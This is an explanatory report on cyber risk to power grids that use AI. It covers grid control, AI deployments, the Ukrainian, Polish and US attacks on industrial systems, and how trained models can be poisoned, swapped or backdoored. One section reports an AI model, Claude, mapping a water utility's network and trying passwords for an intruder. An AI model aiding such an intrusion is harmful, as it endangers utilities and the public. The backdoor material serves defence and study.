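# Cyber threats to energy systems that depend on AI, and how they differ from conventional industrial cyber risk

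## How a power grid is controlled and where AI sits in it

A power grid carries electricity from generators to consumers over lines that meet at substations. The computers, controllers and networks that monitor and operate its equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office systems that handle mail and billing. Utilities have forecast demand with statistical methods for decades. More recently they have added software trained on data, and in a few places that software now sends commands. A trained component may be a small demand forecaster or an agent built on a large language model. Attackers can attack it in ways that have no close match in older equipment. They can replace the trained model, falsify the readings or network records it works from, or mislead it into issuing a harmful command through the proper channel. The damage depends on where the component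 sits in the chain of control and what it is allowed to do without a person's approval.

### Three buses in a triangle

An invented grid with three buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect, shows how the chain works. Identical lines join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 sends 150 MW to a town at bus 3, and bus 2 neither produces nor consumes power. Line 1–3 is rated for 120 MW. Above that, it overheats and sags towards the ground.

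Nobody can tell the power which line to take. Physics fixes the flows, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and when a line opens, its power moves to the remaining lines and may overload them. So the operator has to calculate the split. Voltage on an alternating-current grid swings back and forth fifty or sixty times a second, and the swing at one bus runs slightly ahead of the swing at another. The voltage angle, θ, measures that lead, and power flows from the bus that leads to the bus that lags. For a line without resistance between buses 1 and 2,

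P₁₂ = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The direct-current approximation sets every voltage to its nominal value (1, in scaled units) and replaces the sine by the angle itself, which is nearly exact for small angles. That leaves

P₁₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

The formula has the shape of Ohm's law for direct current, hence the name.

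All the power that reaches bus 2 must leave it, so P₁₂ = P₂₃. Because the lines are identical, θ₁ − θ₂ = θ₂ − θ₃. The angle difference across line 1–3 is therefore twice the difference across line 1–2, so P₁₃ = 2P₁₂. All 150 MW leave bus 1 on lines 1–2 and 1–3, so P₁₂ + 2P₁₂ = 150. The route through bus 2 carries 50 MW and line 1–3 carries 100 MW.

With all three lines in service, the direct line takes two-thirds of any transfer, so it would reach its rating at a transfer of 180 MW. At 150 MW it has 20 MW to spare. If line 1–2 or line 2–3 opens, the direct line has to carry all 150 MW, which is 30 MW above its rating. Operators look for such overloads in advance with the N-1 test, which checks whether the grid would stay within its limits after losing any single element. This grid fails the test at 150 MW. Lines take some minutes to heat up, though, so an operator might accept the risk with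 a remedy ready, such as cutting output at bus 1 and starting a plant near the town.

The direct-current approximation leaves out voltage limits and reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltage without delivering energy. This is acceptable for many purposes. In a review of software for reconfiguring networks, the British system operator NESO judged direct-current calculations sufficient for relieving overheated lines and found full alternating-current methods still too slow for use within the day.

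### From a reading to a command and back

To measure the flow on line 1–3, instrument transformers in the substation at bus 1 scale the line's current and voltage down to levels a meter can handle. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a rugged computer in the same building, turns the result into a number, adds the open or closed status of each breaker and sends both to the control centre. There the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings from every substation, usually every few seconds, displays them on the operators' screens and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold.

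Readings are noisy and some never arrive, so a control room does not use them directly. Its energy management system, the software that supports dispatch, first calculates the most likely voltages and flows from all the readings together, a step called state estimation. This step requires the network model, which is the operator's description of lines, switches, ratings and device settings. The topology data is the part of the network model that records which equipment connects to which.

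Suppose the meters show 103 MW on line 1–3 and 50 MW on each of the other two lines. No set of angles can produce these readings, because the angle difference across line 1–3 is the sum of the other two differences, and the same must hold for the flows. The estimator finds the angles that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the readings and the calculated flows. In practice, it gives more accurate meters more weight. With equal weights, the estimated flows are 102, 51 and 51 MW, each 1 MW from its reading. Bad-data detection then tests whether any remaining gap is too large to be noise.

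Limit checks compare the 102 MW with the 120 MW rating and repeat the calculation with each line out in turn. Dispatch then sets each generator's output to keep cost as low as possible within those limits. If the forecast for bus 3 rises to 190 MW, about two-thirds of that, or 127 MW, would flow on line 1–3. This is above the rating, so dispatch has to draw at least 10 MW from a plant beside the town.

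The resulting command goes back down the same path. For a generator, it is a set-point, a target output for the plant's own controller to meet. For a breaker, it is an instruction to open or close. SCADA passes the breaker command to the RTU, which energises the coil that moves the breaker, and a contact on the breaker reports the new position. That report updates the topology data, and if the breaker has disconnected a line, the next state estimate leaves that line out. Operators therefore use the same instruments and links to see that a command is needed and to check what it did.

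### Milliseconds, seconds and hours

Some events happen too fast for the control centre to handle. When a tree touches a line, a protective relay in the substation detects the surge of current and trips the breaker, typically in about a tenth of a second. The relay acts on its own measurements and fixed settings, without instructions from the control centre.

Grid operators have to keep generation equal to demand from second to second. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an account of practice at the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid, describes this task as holding the frequency at 50 hertz. Any gap between generation and demand pushes the frequency away from that value. Governors on the generators react within seconds, adding power as the frequency falls. A control-centre program called automatic generation control then adjusts the generators' set-points every few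 seconds until the frequency returns to 50 hertz.

Dispatch works over minutes to hours, and planning for it starts the day before. The British control room schedules generating units a day ahead and again up to four hours ahead, according to NESO's *Volta*, a project outline for a scheduling adviser. Most learned components in grid operation work at this pace, which gives a person time to read a recommendation and reject it.

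### Training, weights, inference and updates

A simple forecaster for bus 3 might predict the town's demand in megawatts as 90 plus 3 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. Training finds the 90 and the 3. A program starts with arbitrary numbers, compares the predictions with past demand, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Training a language model begins the same way, but on text. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which the error measures how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment, followed by stages that use example answers and human preferences. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulated grid, and the training program makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely, without needing a record of right answers.

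The numbers a model learns in training are called its weights. The toy model has two, and a large language model has billions. The weights are stored in a file that is, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who replaces the file changes the behaviour of everything downstream. An engineer can predict what a relay will do by reading its settings, but cannot do the same with billions of weights. In joint guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC (the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies), nine national agencies warn that the difficulty of explaining a model's output makes errors hard to diagnose and audits hard to carry out.

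Inference is the use of a trained model's fixed weights on new input. The toy forecaster returns 150 MW at 20 °C and 180 MW at 30 °C, the transfer at which line 1–3 reaches its rating. A one-degree error in the temperature feed shifts the predicted flow on that line by 2 MW, even though the weights are unchanged. A language model's input is a single sequence of text that combines the user's request with any documents and tool results the surrounding software has added. The output depends heavily on that context, as Rojas and colleagues point out. Next-word prediction does not enforce the laws of physics, and a figure the model made up reads as fluently as one from a proper solver.

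A model's weights normally stay fixed during inference, while the grid keeps changing. If a data centre opens beside the town, the toy forecaster's predictions will be too low every day until someone retrains it, a problem known as model drift. An update changes the weights and can make the model worse in cases it used to handle well. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's report on a 2026 panel of practitioners, describes the usual compromise. Operators' feedback guides later versions, but nobody retrains the model continuously on the live state of the grid, because a control room needs behaviour it can validate and reproduce.

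### Levels of control

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort OT equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network. The levels apply to a grid roughly as follows.

| Level | Equipment in a grid | Learned components | Authority |
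|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, breakers | None as a rule; source of training data | None |
| 1 | Relays, RTUs, controllers of inverters and batteries | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection and load balancing | Can act alone, within fixed limits |
| 2 | SCADA, operators' screens | Anomaly detection on readings and alarms | Advise |
| 3 | Energy management system, data archives | Forecasting, stability assessment, topology control, dispatch | Mostly advise; a few act alone |
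| 4–5 | Planning and business systems | Maintenance priorities; language-model agents for outage review and grid studies | Advise, or act after approval |

Whether a component advises a person or acts alone (the last column) matters more for security than its level. A person still has to accept advice based on a false input, whereas a component that acts alone can turn that input into a command within the same cycle.

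### In service in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in the grid. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize equipment maintenance, but that outputs nobody can audit limit wider use. Forecasts are only advisory, but they often feed directly into the dispatch calculation, so a wrong forecast can change generators' output before any operator has reviewed it.

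Machine-learning components that monitor readings and alarms also advise operators. Grid operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. In the Chinese province of Zhejiang, the utility State Grid Jiaxing runs an assistant named Qihang for its distribution network, the lower-voltage grid that reaches customers. According to China Daily (2025), Qihang flags anomalies, drafts operating tickets at a click and sends out work orders automatically, while the dispatcher decides on switching. It helped a dispatcher handle a tripped line a few hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. In a pilot in one city, it cut the time dispatchers spent looking up information by 30 per cent.

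Topology control means opening or closing lines, or rearranging connections inside substations, to steer power away from an overloaded line. It costs almost nothing compared with paying generators to change their output. The Dutch transmission operator TenneT has a tool for this called GridOptions. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a paper in the repository of Delft University of Technology, counts it among the first AI-based decision-support tools in transmission control rooms. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version. On the evening before each business day, it runs direct-current calculations for the permitted configurations of nine substations, with all lines in service and with each element out in turn. It discards configurations that cause overloads, searches for good sequences of the rest through the day, and narrows these to about 20 or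 30. A commercial simulator then checks them with full alternating-current calculations, and the operator chooses. This version uses search and optimisation without any training, so it has no weights for an attacker to replace, but it still depends on the grid records and power forecasts it receives.

Grid operators and utilities now use language-model agents in production for work that surrounds real-time control. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or lines out of service. CAISO and the vendor OATI have built a group of agents that review these requests overnight. Khuhro reports that the agents process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, flag anomalies and cite the operating procedures behind each answer, and that human reviewers make the final decisions. These figures come from the company that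 sells the product. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* adds that OATI trained the underlying models on past outages, internal dictionaries and procedures, and that staff tested the agents one at a time because such systems can hallucinate. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* describes how agents from Amazon Web Services prepare and run parts of the studies that new power plants need before they can connect to Duke Energy's grid, while engineers direct the work and make the decisions.

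American operators say this restraint is policy. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, uses a Google-built tool to review connection applications. PJM's chief strategy officer wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the company was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026).

Swissgrid has gone further by automating its use of control energy, the reserve power bought to correct an imbalance. Its Optimizer Autopilot predicts how much the country will need, then picks the cheapest offers and activates them without human intervention. Steiner recounts that it began as a decision aid that control-room staff distrusted and hardly used. Between January and May 2025, the company turned it into an autopilot in live operation, and operators now review its results at intervals. They used to do this job by hand, so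 it belongs to the slower end of balancing, much slower than the governors that react in seconds.

A second case of independent action comes from Xinchang County, also in Zhejiang, where State Grid is piloting a dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning. Of the deployments described here, this one gives a learned component the most direct control over grid equipment. On 12 June 2026, strong sunshine raised solar output until power began to flow backwards out of the local network. The agent issued commands to stop hydropower units and changed the operating mode of five lines, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), which mentions no human approval.

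AI is also starting to control energy storage. Virtual power plants pool many small batteries and flexible consumers so that they behave like one plant. In Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong, they draw on batteries at data centres. Dialogue Earth, citing state media, reports that AI predicts demand and dispatches the power.

### Prototypes and trials

Stability assessment determines whether the grid would settle after a disturbance or lose generators and lines in a cascade. Full simulations are slow, so researchers want trained models to stand in for them. POWER magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy is paying Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to apply AI to the fastest disturbances, those that large new loads cause. Models that learn the result of a power-flow calculation directly are more mature. Argonne National Laboratory said in November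 2026 that one of these had run 4,000 times faster in demonstrations than most utilities can manage, according to MeriTalk (2026). These models advise, but they would also take over calculations that engineers now use to catch bad recommendations, so an error in one could remove a check as well as introduce a mistake.

Reinforcement learning does very well at topology control on small test grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. The agent acts alone on a simulated 14-bus grid, in runs of 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. The grid survived an average of 10.5 per cent of the steps with no intervention and 98.43 per cent with the best agent. Agents given only the loading of each line learned faster and more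 steadily than agents given full telemetry. In practice, NESO found only a handful of transmission operators trying machine learning for topology control, all at an early stage.

Inverters convert the direct current of solar panels and batteries into alternating current. They adjust their output too often for anyone to approve each change, so a learned controller inside one would have to act without human approval. The most comparable large trial involved electricity demand rather than inverters. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes how operators sent more than 200 simulated grid events to a London data centre over five days in December 2025. Software from Emerald AI cut the centre's consumption by up to 40 per cent each time a cut was required, while critical computing continued.

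Language-model agents that call grid software are at the prototype stage in several places. Rojas and colleagues argue that the language model should only plan and explain, a trusted solver should do the computing, and a separate check should pass before any number reaches the operator. An agent built this way repaired 17 of 39 simulated cases in which the loss of an element had broken a limit. The French transmission operator RTE has connected agents to its own simulator through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give language models access to software functions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes 34 such functions, including loading a network, altering it, calculating its flows and running an N-1 analysis. One agent proposes a plan, a person validates it, and other agents carry it out on a simulated copy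 of the grid. RTE's researchers also want to restrict functions by user role, so that operations staff could not call the ones planners use to change the network's structure.

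## Conventional industrial cyber risk and the practice built against it

Attackers have opened breakers and stopped a steam turbine without tampering with any machine-learning component. They got in through weak logins and exposed equipment, then misused the control system's ordinary functions. Engineers developed the main industrial security standards with such attacks in mind, and utilities now rely on the same standards to protect AI forecasters, advisers and agents.

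### From the way in to the equipment

Attacks on plants and substations often start far from the site. Some attackers get in through the office network, using an infected attachment or a stolen password. Others log in through the remote access that engineers and suppliers use for maintenance. The most direct route is a control device connected straight to the internet. Operators used to keep OT physically separate from other networks, but they now monitor and manage much of it remotely, as The Record reported in an article on British guidance for connecting it safely.

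The intruder then has to find the machines that matter, which can take months of collecting passwords and copying files. According to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the security company Dragos found that several groups now map control loops, the circuits of sensor, controller and actuator that keep a process steady. They also take configuration files and alarm data, whereas earlier intruders mostly just looked around. Attackers need this knowledge to cause deliberate damage, because a breaker's number doesn't show what the breaker feeds. Less skilled groups skip this research. A December advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes activists who reach control devices through poorly secured remote-desktop connections and often misunderstand the process they are disrupting, which makes accidental damage more likely.

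Much of the control logic in industrial equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read sensors and operate valves, pumps and motors according to a fixed program. An attacker can rewrite that program, or alter the readings on the operators' screens so that a dangerous state looks normal. An attacker can often also send unauthorized commands without rewriting anything. Many industrial protocols date from when networks were isolated and don't verify who sent a message, so a breaker will execute any correctly formed command that reaches it.

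### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

The first blackout known to result from a cyberattack began when attackers emailed infected documents to staff at Ukrainian distribution companies. The attackers spent months collecting passwords for the remote connection into the control networks. On 23 December 2015 they took over operators' workstations and opened breakers at dozens of substations, while some operators watched their cursors move. About 250,000 people lost power, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The attackers also corrupted the devices that linked the control centres to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours.

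A year later, attackers struck a single transmission substation near Kyiv. This time malware issued the breaker commands directly, in the protocols that grid equipment uses, and part of the capital lost power for about an hour. The malware also contained a module for disabling protective relays, but the module did not work. If it had, crews could have put lines back into service with no relay ready to trip them.

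### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, reconstructs most of the attack. Each affected farm had an internet-facing gateway for remote maintenance that required only a password. Behind it, many devices still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware (a device's built-in software) onto remote terminal units (RTUs), which then restarted endlessly.

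The distribution operators could no longer see or control the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating. The intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too, but CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At some sites, the attackers tried to break into the operators' local display computer but failed because someone had changed the default password, and the machine was left undamaged.

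The larger heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders were in its office network in the spring and again late in the year, although investigators could not fully confirm that they were the same people. On 29 December the intruders launched a wiper, a program that destroys files. Antivirus software missed it, but a separate monitoring tool had planted decoy files on the computers and halted the wiper on more than 100 machines once the decoys began to change.

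The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the attack, which took more than three months to piece together. The attackers got in by taking over a cellular router at one of the wind farms. The router was part of a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with its substations. A controller at the heat plant was on the same network, still had its default password, and was connected to the plant's control systems. The attackers explored those systems for a week. Early on 29 December they stopped several PLCs and locked them with a new password, which shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment.

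Maintenance was under way that morning, and the plant's managers first thought a contractor's mistake had caused the stoppage. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded the logic from backups, starting while the intruders were still in the network. The reset erased the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took so long. No customers lost heat or electricity.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute them with moderate confidence to a different group.

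### Exposed controllers in 2026

The attackers in the Polish case needed several steps to reach a turbine, but attackers in the United States needed very few to reach industrial controllers. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies, describes a campaign against PLCs that their owners had left reachable from the internet. The victims included energy companies, water utilities and local governments. The attackers rented servers, ran the manufacturers' programming software on them and connected to badly configured controllers. The agencies say they are not reporting a new vulnerability in the products.

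The intruders copied each controller's project file, which holds its program and settings, and then changed or deleted parts of the logic. They also altered the data on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become unsafe without alerting anyone. At one site, the new file kept the logic that downstream equipment depended on and added instructions that overrode safe operating limits. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

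Another wave of attacks, which began on 27 July 2026, hit water utilities in at least seven states. According to the security company LevelBlue, the attackers changed passwords and network addresses, so some utilities lost the ability to monitor or control equipment. Investigators found that outside contractors had set up the same network layout at several of the utilities, which means one contractor's habits can expose many sites to the same attack.

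Officials have published much less about the British generator reportedly knocked offline for four days that month. The energy department confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider system was never at risk, in a statement carried by The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The length of the stoppage and the link to Iran come from newspapers. The Jerusalem Post noted that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, did not say who was behind the incident or when and where it happened.

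Cybersecurity Dive reports that officials confirmed an attack linked to Iran, but the government statement it quotes does not mention Iran. It also reports that a group called APT Iran denied Iranian involvement, and that officials did not say whether anyone had tampered with PLCs. According to Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings*, it is also unknown how the attackers got in and why the plant stopped. The case is therefore evidence that a cyberattack can probably stop a small plant for days, but weak evidence of how the attack was carried out or who was behind it.

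It also exposes a gap in regulation. Shanks had told Parliament a year earlier that critical energy operators must meet a minimum standard under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but a government source told the Telegraph that this plant was too small for the mandatory reporting rules. On 27 August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers were increasingly targeting internet-exposed OT, including in the UK (summarised in CADE, *UK NCSC warns of growing risk from internet-exposed operational technology*).

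### Attackers who use AI

AI already helps some attackers along this route. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The security firm Gambit recovered the intruder's materials. Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them AI-written scripts, and reported its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

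In January 2026 the intruder, already in the utility's office network, asked Claude to explore it. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the control systems, and identified it as a possible route into those systems. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control systems.

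AI made the attacker faster. Claude wrote a 17,000-line toolkit with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques, and revised it as attempts succeeded or failed. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes the head of another security company, who says that AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero". The Monterrey evidence supports the narrower claim that AI made a possible way in easier to find. The attempt to get in still failed because the password was not on the list of those tried. Dragos, whose business is OT security, concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities also need to monitor their control networks, although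 prevention was enough in this case.

More specialised use followed within months. In August 2026, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned of AI-generated attack scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, aimed at Siemens PLCs in energy, water and other industries. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation, and recommended familiar measures, including patching, isolating systems from the internet and using strong access controls. The quality of AI-written tools varies. In the attack on the Polish manufacturer, CERT Polska found a file-destroying function that a language model had probably written. Its method looked like a shortcut but was much slower than overwriting each file from start to finish.

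The intruders in these incidents used AI models but did not attack any, and the victims need not have had a learned component at all. An attack on AI targets a learned component in the victim's system. If the utility had had no learned components, the Monterrey intrusion would have gone ahead unchanged, whereas an attack on a demand forecaster would have had no target. An attacker can also combine the two by using one model to attack another.

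### What the standards require

IEC 62443, an international family of standards for industrial automation, divides a site into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. Controlled paths called conduits connect the zones. On the three-bus grid, the RTU and relay at bus 1 could form one zone and the energy management system another, with the SCADA link as the conduit. The owner sets a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against well-funded specialists).

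In North America, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid are legally bound by the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the reliability body NERC. They classify their control systems by how much harm misuse could do to the grid, and the strictest rules apply to the systems that could do the most. For those systems, utilities must define an electronic perimeter, allow only traffic with a stated reason to cross it, require multi-factor authentication for remote logins, and have tested recovery plans. CIP-010-4, the version of the configuration standard that took effect in October 2022, also requires them to record a baseline of each system's firmware, software, open network ports and patches, and to authorise any change from it. They must check the most critical systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. The standards don't cover most local distribution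 equipment.

NIST SP 800-82, a guide from the US standards agency, recommends much the same layers of protection, and its advice is voluntary for private utilities. It emphasizes how office security habits can harm OT. A network scan that is harmless to a laptop can crash an old controller, and an automatic restart after a patch can stop a process. Engineers therefore test changes on spare equipment first and install patches during planned outages.

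### What each defence takes for granted

Zones and conduits work only if the owner knows every path, and many owners do not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partners warned in October 2025 that OT systems are so large, complex and old that organisations can lack an overall view of them. The Polish heat plant is an example. The distribution operator required all traffic with the wind farm's RTU to pass through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder to cross into the operator's own network, and the farm complied. But nobody had set rules for the router's administration page, which was on the farm's ordinary network. The private mobile network also let any connected device contact any other. CERT Polska now advises plants to trust such a network no more than the internet unless they can verify its security.

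Allowlists name the programs that may run on a machine, or the devices that may contact a controller, and block the rest. The FBI and its partners recommend them for PLCs, and a list of expected senders would have blocked the rented servers used in the 2026 campaign. An allowlist does not block harmful commands from a permitted sender that an attacker has taken over. In Ukraine in 2015, the harmful commands came from the operators' own workstations, which any sensible list would have included.

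Change control requires someone to request, approve and record each change to logic or settings. Engineers can then compare the program running on a PLC with a known-good copy, and treat any unexplained difference as a fault or an attack. The comparison would expose the added instructions that the FBI found, even though the equipment downstream still seemed to work. This method works only if the reference copy is clean and someone makes the comparison.

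Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes while it is in the run position. The switch also locks in whatever program the controller already holds, so the agencies tell owners to check the program before turning the switch to run. Digital signatures on firmware offer similar protection, because the device can reject files the manufacturer did not sign. Some of the Polish RTUs supported this check, but it was off by default and nobody had turned it on. CERT Polska adds that a known flaw could have let an attacker bypass the check even if it had been on.

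Backups let operators restore programs after an attack, and at the Polish heat plant they kept the outage short. The agencies advise keeping backups offline, where an intruder cannot alter them, and inspecting each one before use, since a backup made after the break-in may contain the attacker's logic. Restoring a program also requires working hardware. After the Polish attacks, the American cybersecurity and energy agencies urged operators to plan for devices that no longer function and to make suppliers change default passwords, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

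Independent protection is meant to keep working when everything else has failed. A relay will disconnect an overloaded line whatever the control centre's screens show. This protection is only valuable if it is truly separate from the control system. The attackers in the 2026 campaign could disable shutdowns because the shutdown logic was in the project files they were already changing. A separate safety controller that they couldn't reach would have kept its logic. Relays can be exposed too. At two Polish sites, the intruders reached protection relays over the network and deleted files the relays needed to run.

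Manual operation requires trained people who can get to the site and equipment that still responds to manual controls. Ukraine's distribution companies had both in 2015, but a modern solar farm with no staff may have no trained people nearby and no way to run the equipment by hand.

### Behaviour that someone wrote down

Suppose a PLC at bus 1 lowers the generator's output whenever line 1–3 carries more than 120 MW, and an attacker changes the threshold to 160 MW. An engineer who compares the program with the approved copy will see the difference at once and can check the line's rating to confirm which number is right. The engineer can also read the program and work out what the PLC will do at 119 MW and at 121 MW.

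Several of the defences above depend on one person having specified a component's correct behaviour, so that another can check the component against the specification. An engineer can set a relay because the equipment's limits are known. The author of an allowlist can write down the permitted messages in advance, and whoever inspects a backup knows what the logic is supposed to do. Firewalls, strong logins and network separation depend much less on such a specification, because they can keep intruders away from a file of model weights just as well as from a PLC program.

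The toy forecaster from the first section predicts demand as 90 plus 3 times the temperature. Suppose someone changes the 3 to 2.8. A comparison with the approved copy also reveals this change, but engineers can't look up the correct number in a rating or wiring diagram. An engineer may have retrained the model because the town bought more efficient air conditioners, or an attacker may want the forecast to be too low. At 30 °C, the change lowers predicted demand from 180 MW to 174 MW and the expected flow on line 1–3 from 120 MW to 116 MW. Engineers can only tell which version was better by comparing the forecasts with demand on later hot days.

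An engineer who compares two versions of a large model learns little more than that they differ. If the model file exactly matches the approved copy, the operator knows that nobody has replaced the model since its approval. The match does not prove that the model behaves well in conditions its testers never tried, and it does not protect the model's input. If someone falsifies the temperature reading, the forecast will be wrong even though the file still matches the approved copy.

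## Substituted and tampered models

By the time a utility approves a forecaster for bus 3, someone has gathered years of meter readings, trained the model on them, stored the result and tested it. Another company often does this work. The vendor OATI, for example, trained the models behind CAISO's outage agents. Comparing a model with its approved copy reveals only changes made after approval, so an attacker who gains access before approval can get a tampered model approved.

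### Who can change a model, and when

| Step | Who could change the model | Would a comparison with the approved copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Anyone who controls a meter, an RTU, the data archive or a purchased weather feed | No |
| Training | The engineers or outside company doing it; suppliers of the software libraries they use | No |
| Storage before approval | Anyone who can write to the store | No |
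| Approval | Whoever holds the signing key | No |
| Conversion for the control-room computer | Whoever makes the smaller or faster version | Only if the utility approved the converted version |
| Delivery and running | Administrators of the network and computer, or an intruder with their passwords | Yes |
| Running at a vendor | The vendor's staff, or an intruder there | No, because the utility has no file to compare |

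An attacker can change what a forecasting model learns by falsifying some of the past readings it is trained on, and may not need to touch the model itself. Engineers call this poisoning the training data. *Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (Rashid, Gurung and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with lasting access to one source of readings, such as a compromised RTU or a job handling meter data. Small falsifications can stay within the normal spread of the data and so pass through statistical filters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance written with agencies in several other countries, suggests quarantining new data and testing it before internal use.

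Outsourced training gives an attacker much more control. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that uploads its data and model design to a training service run by the attacker. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure, but not the design, which the customer can inspect. Later, an attacker may need only a stolen password for the system that builds and releases models to replace the finished model file. Such attacks already happen outside the energy sector. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) cites surveys that list replaced models and compromised model-sharing sites.

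### Swaps, edits, backdoors and silent updates

In model substitution, an attacker replaces an approved model with another that the system accepts as the approved one, either by swapping the whole file or by editing some of the weights in place. The change to the toy forecaster's weight from 3 to 2.8 was an edit of this second kind, and engineers would eventually notice it in the forecast errors.

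A backdoor is harder to notice because the model gives wrong outputs only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Suppose the forecaster normally predicts demand in MW as 90 plus 3 times the temperature in °C, but predicts 30 MW less when the trigger appears in recent readings. On a 35 °C day, the town will need 195 MW. With a correct forecast, dispatch draws at least 15 MW from the plant beside the town, which keeps line 1–3 within its 120 MW rating. With the trigger present, the forecast is 165 MW and the expected flow on the line is 110 MW, so dispatch leaves the plant off. When the real demand arrives, the line carries 130 MW. SCADA shows the overload, but if the plant needs an hour to start, the operator may have to disconnect customers.

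Attackers usually train a backdoor into a model before the utility approves it, so the utility tests, signs and installs the model like any other. If a model runs on a vendor's computers, the utility never receives a file, and the vendor can change the weights or the instructions given to the model without telling anyone. Most such changes are innocent, but the utility can't easily tell them from hostile ones.

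### What a hash or a signature establishes

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Comparing a model's hash with the listed one therefore reveals a substituted or altered model, unless the attacker can also replace the listed hash.

A digital signature removes that weakness. The approver signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key's holder signed exactly this file. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the model behaves well. If an engineer tests a backdoored model, sees nothing wrong and signs it, the file will pass later signature checks with the backdoor still in it.

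Large language models commonly run as compressed copies, in which each weight has been rounded to a few bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The developer signs the original, but a third party often makes the copy, which that signature does not cover. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular compressed format, 198 of which contained a model file. None of the 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the compressed files byte for byte. The missing item was always the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, which can affect how the weights are rounded.

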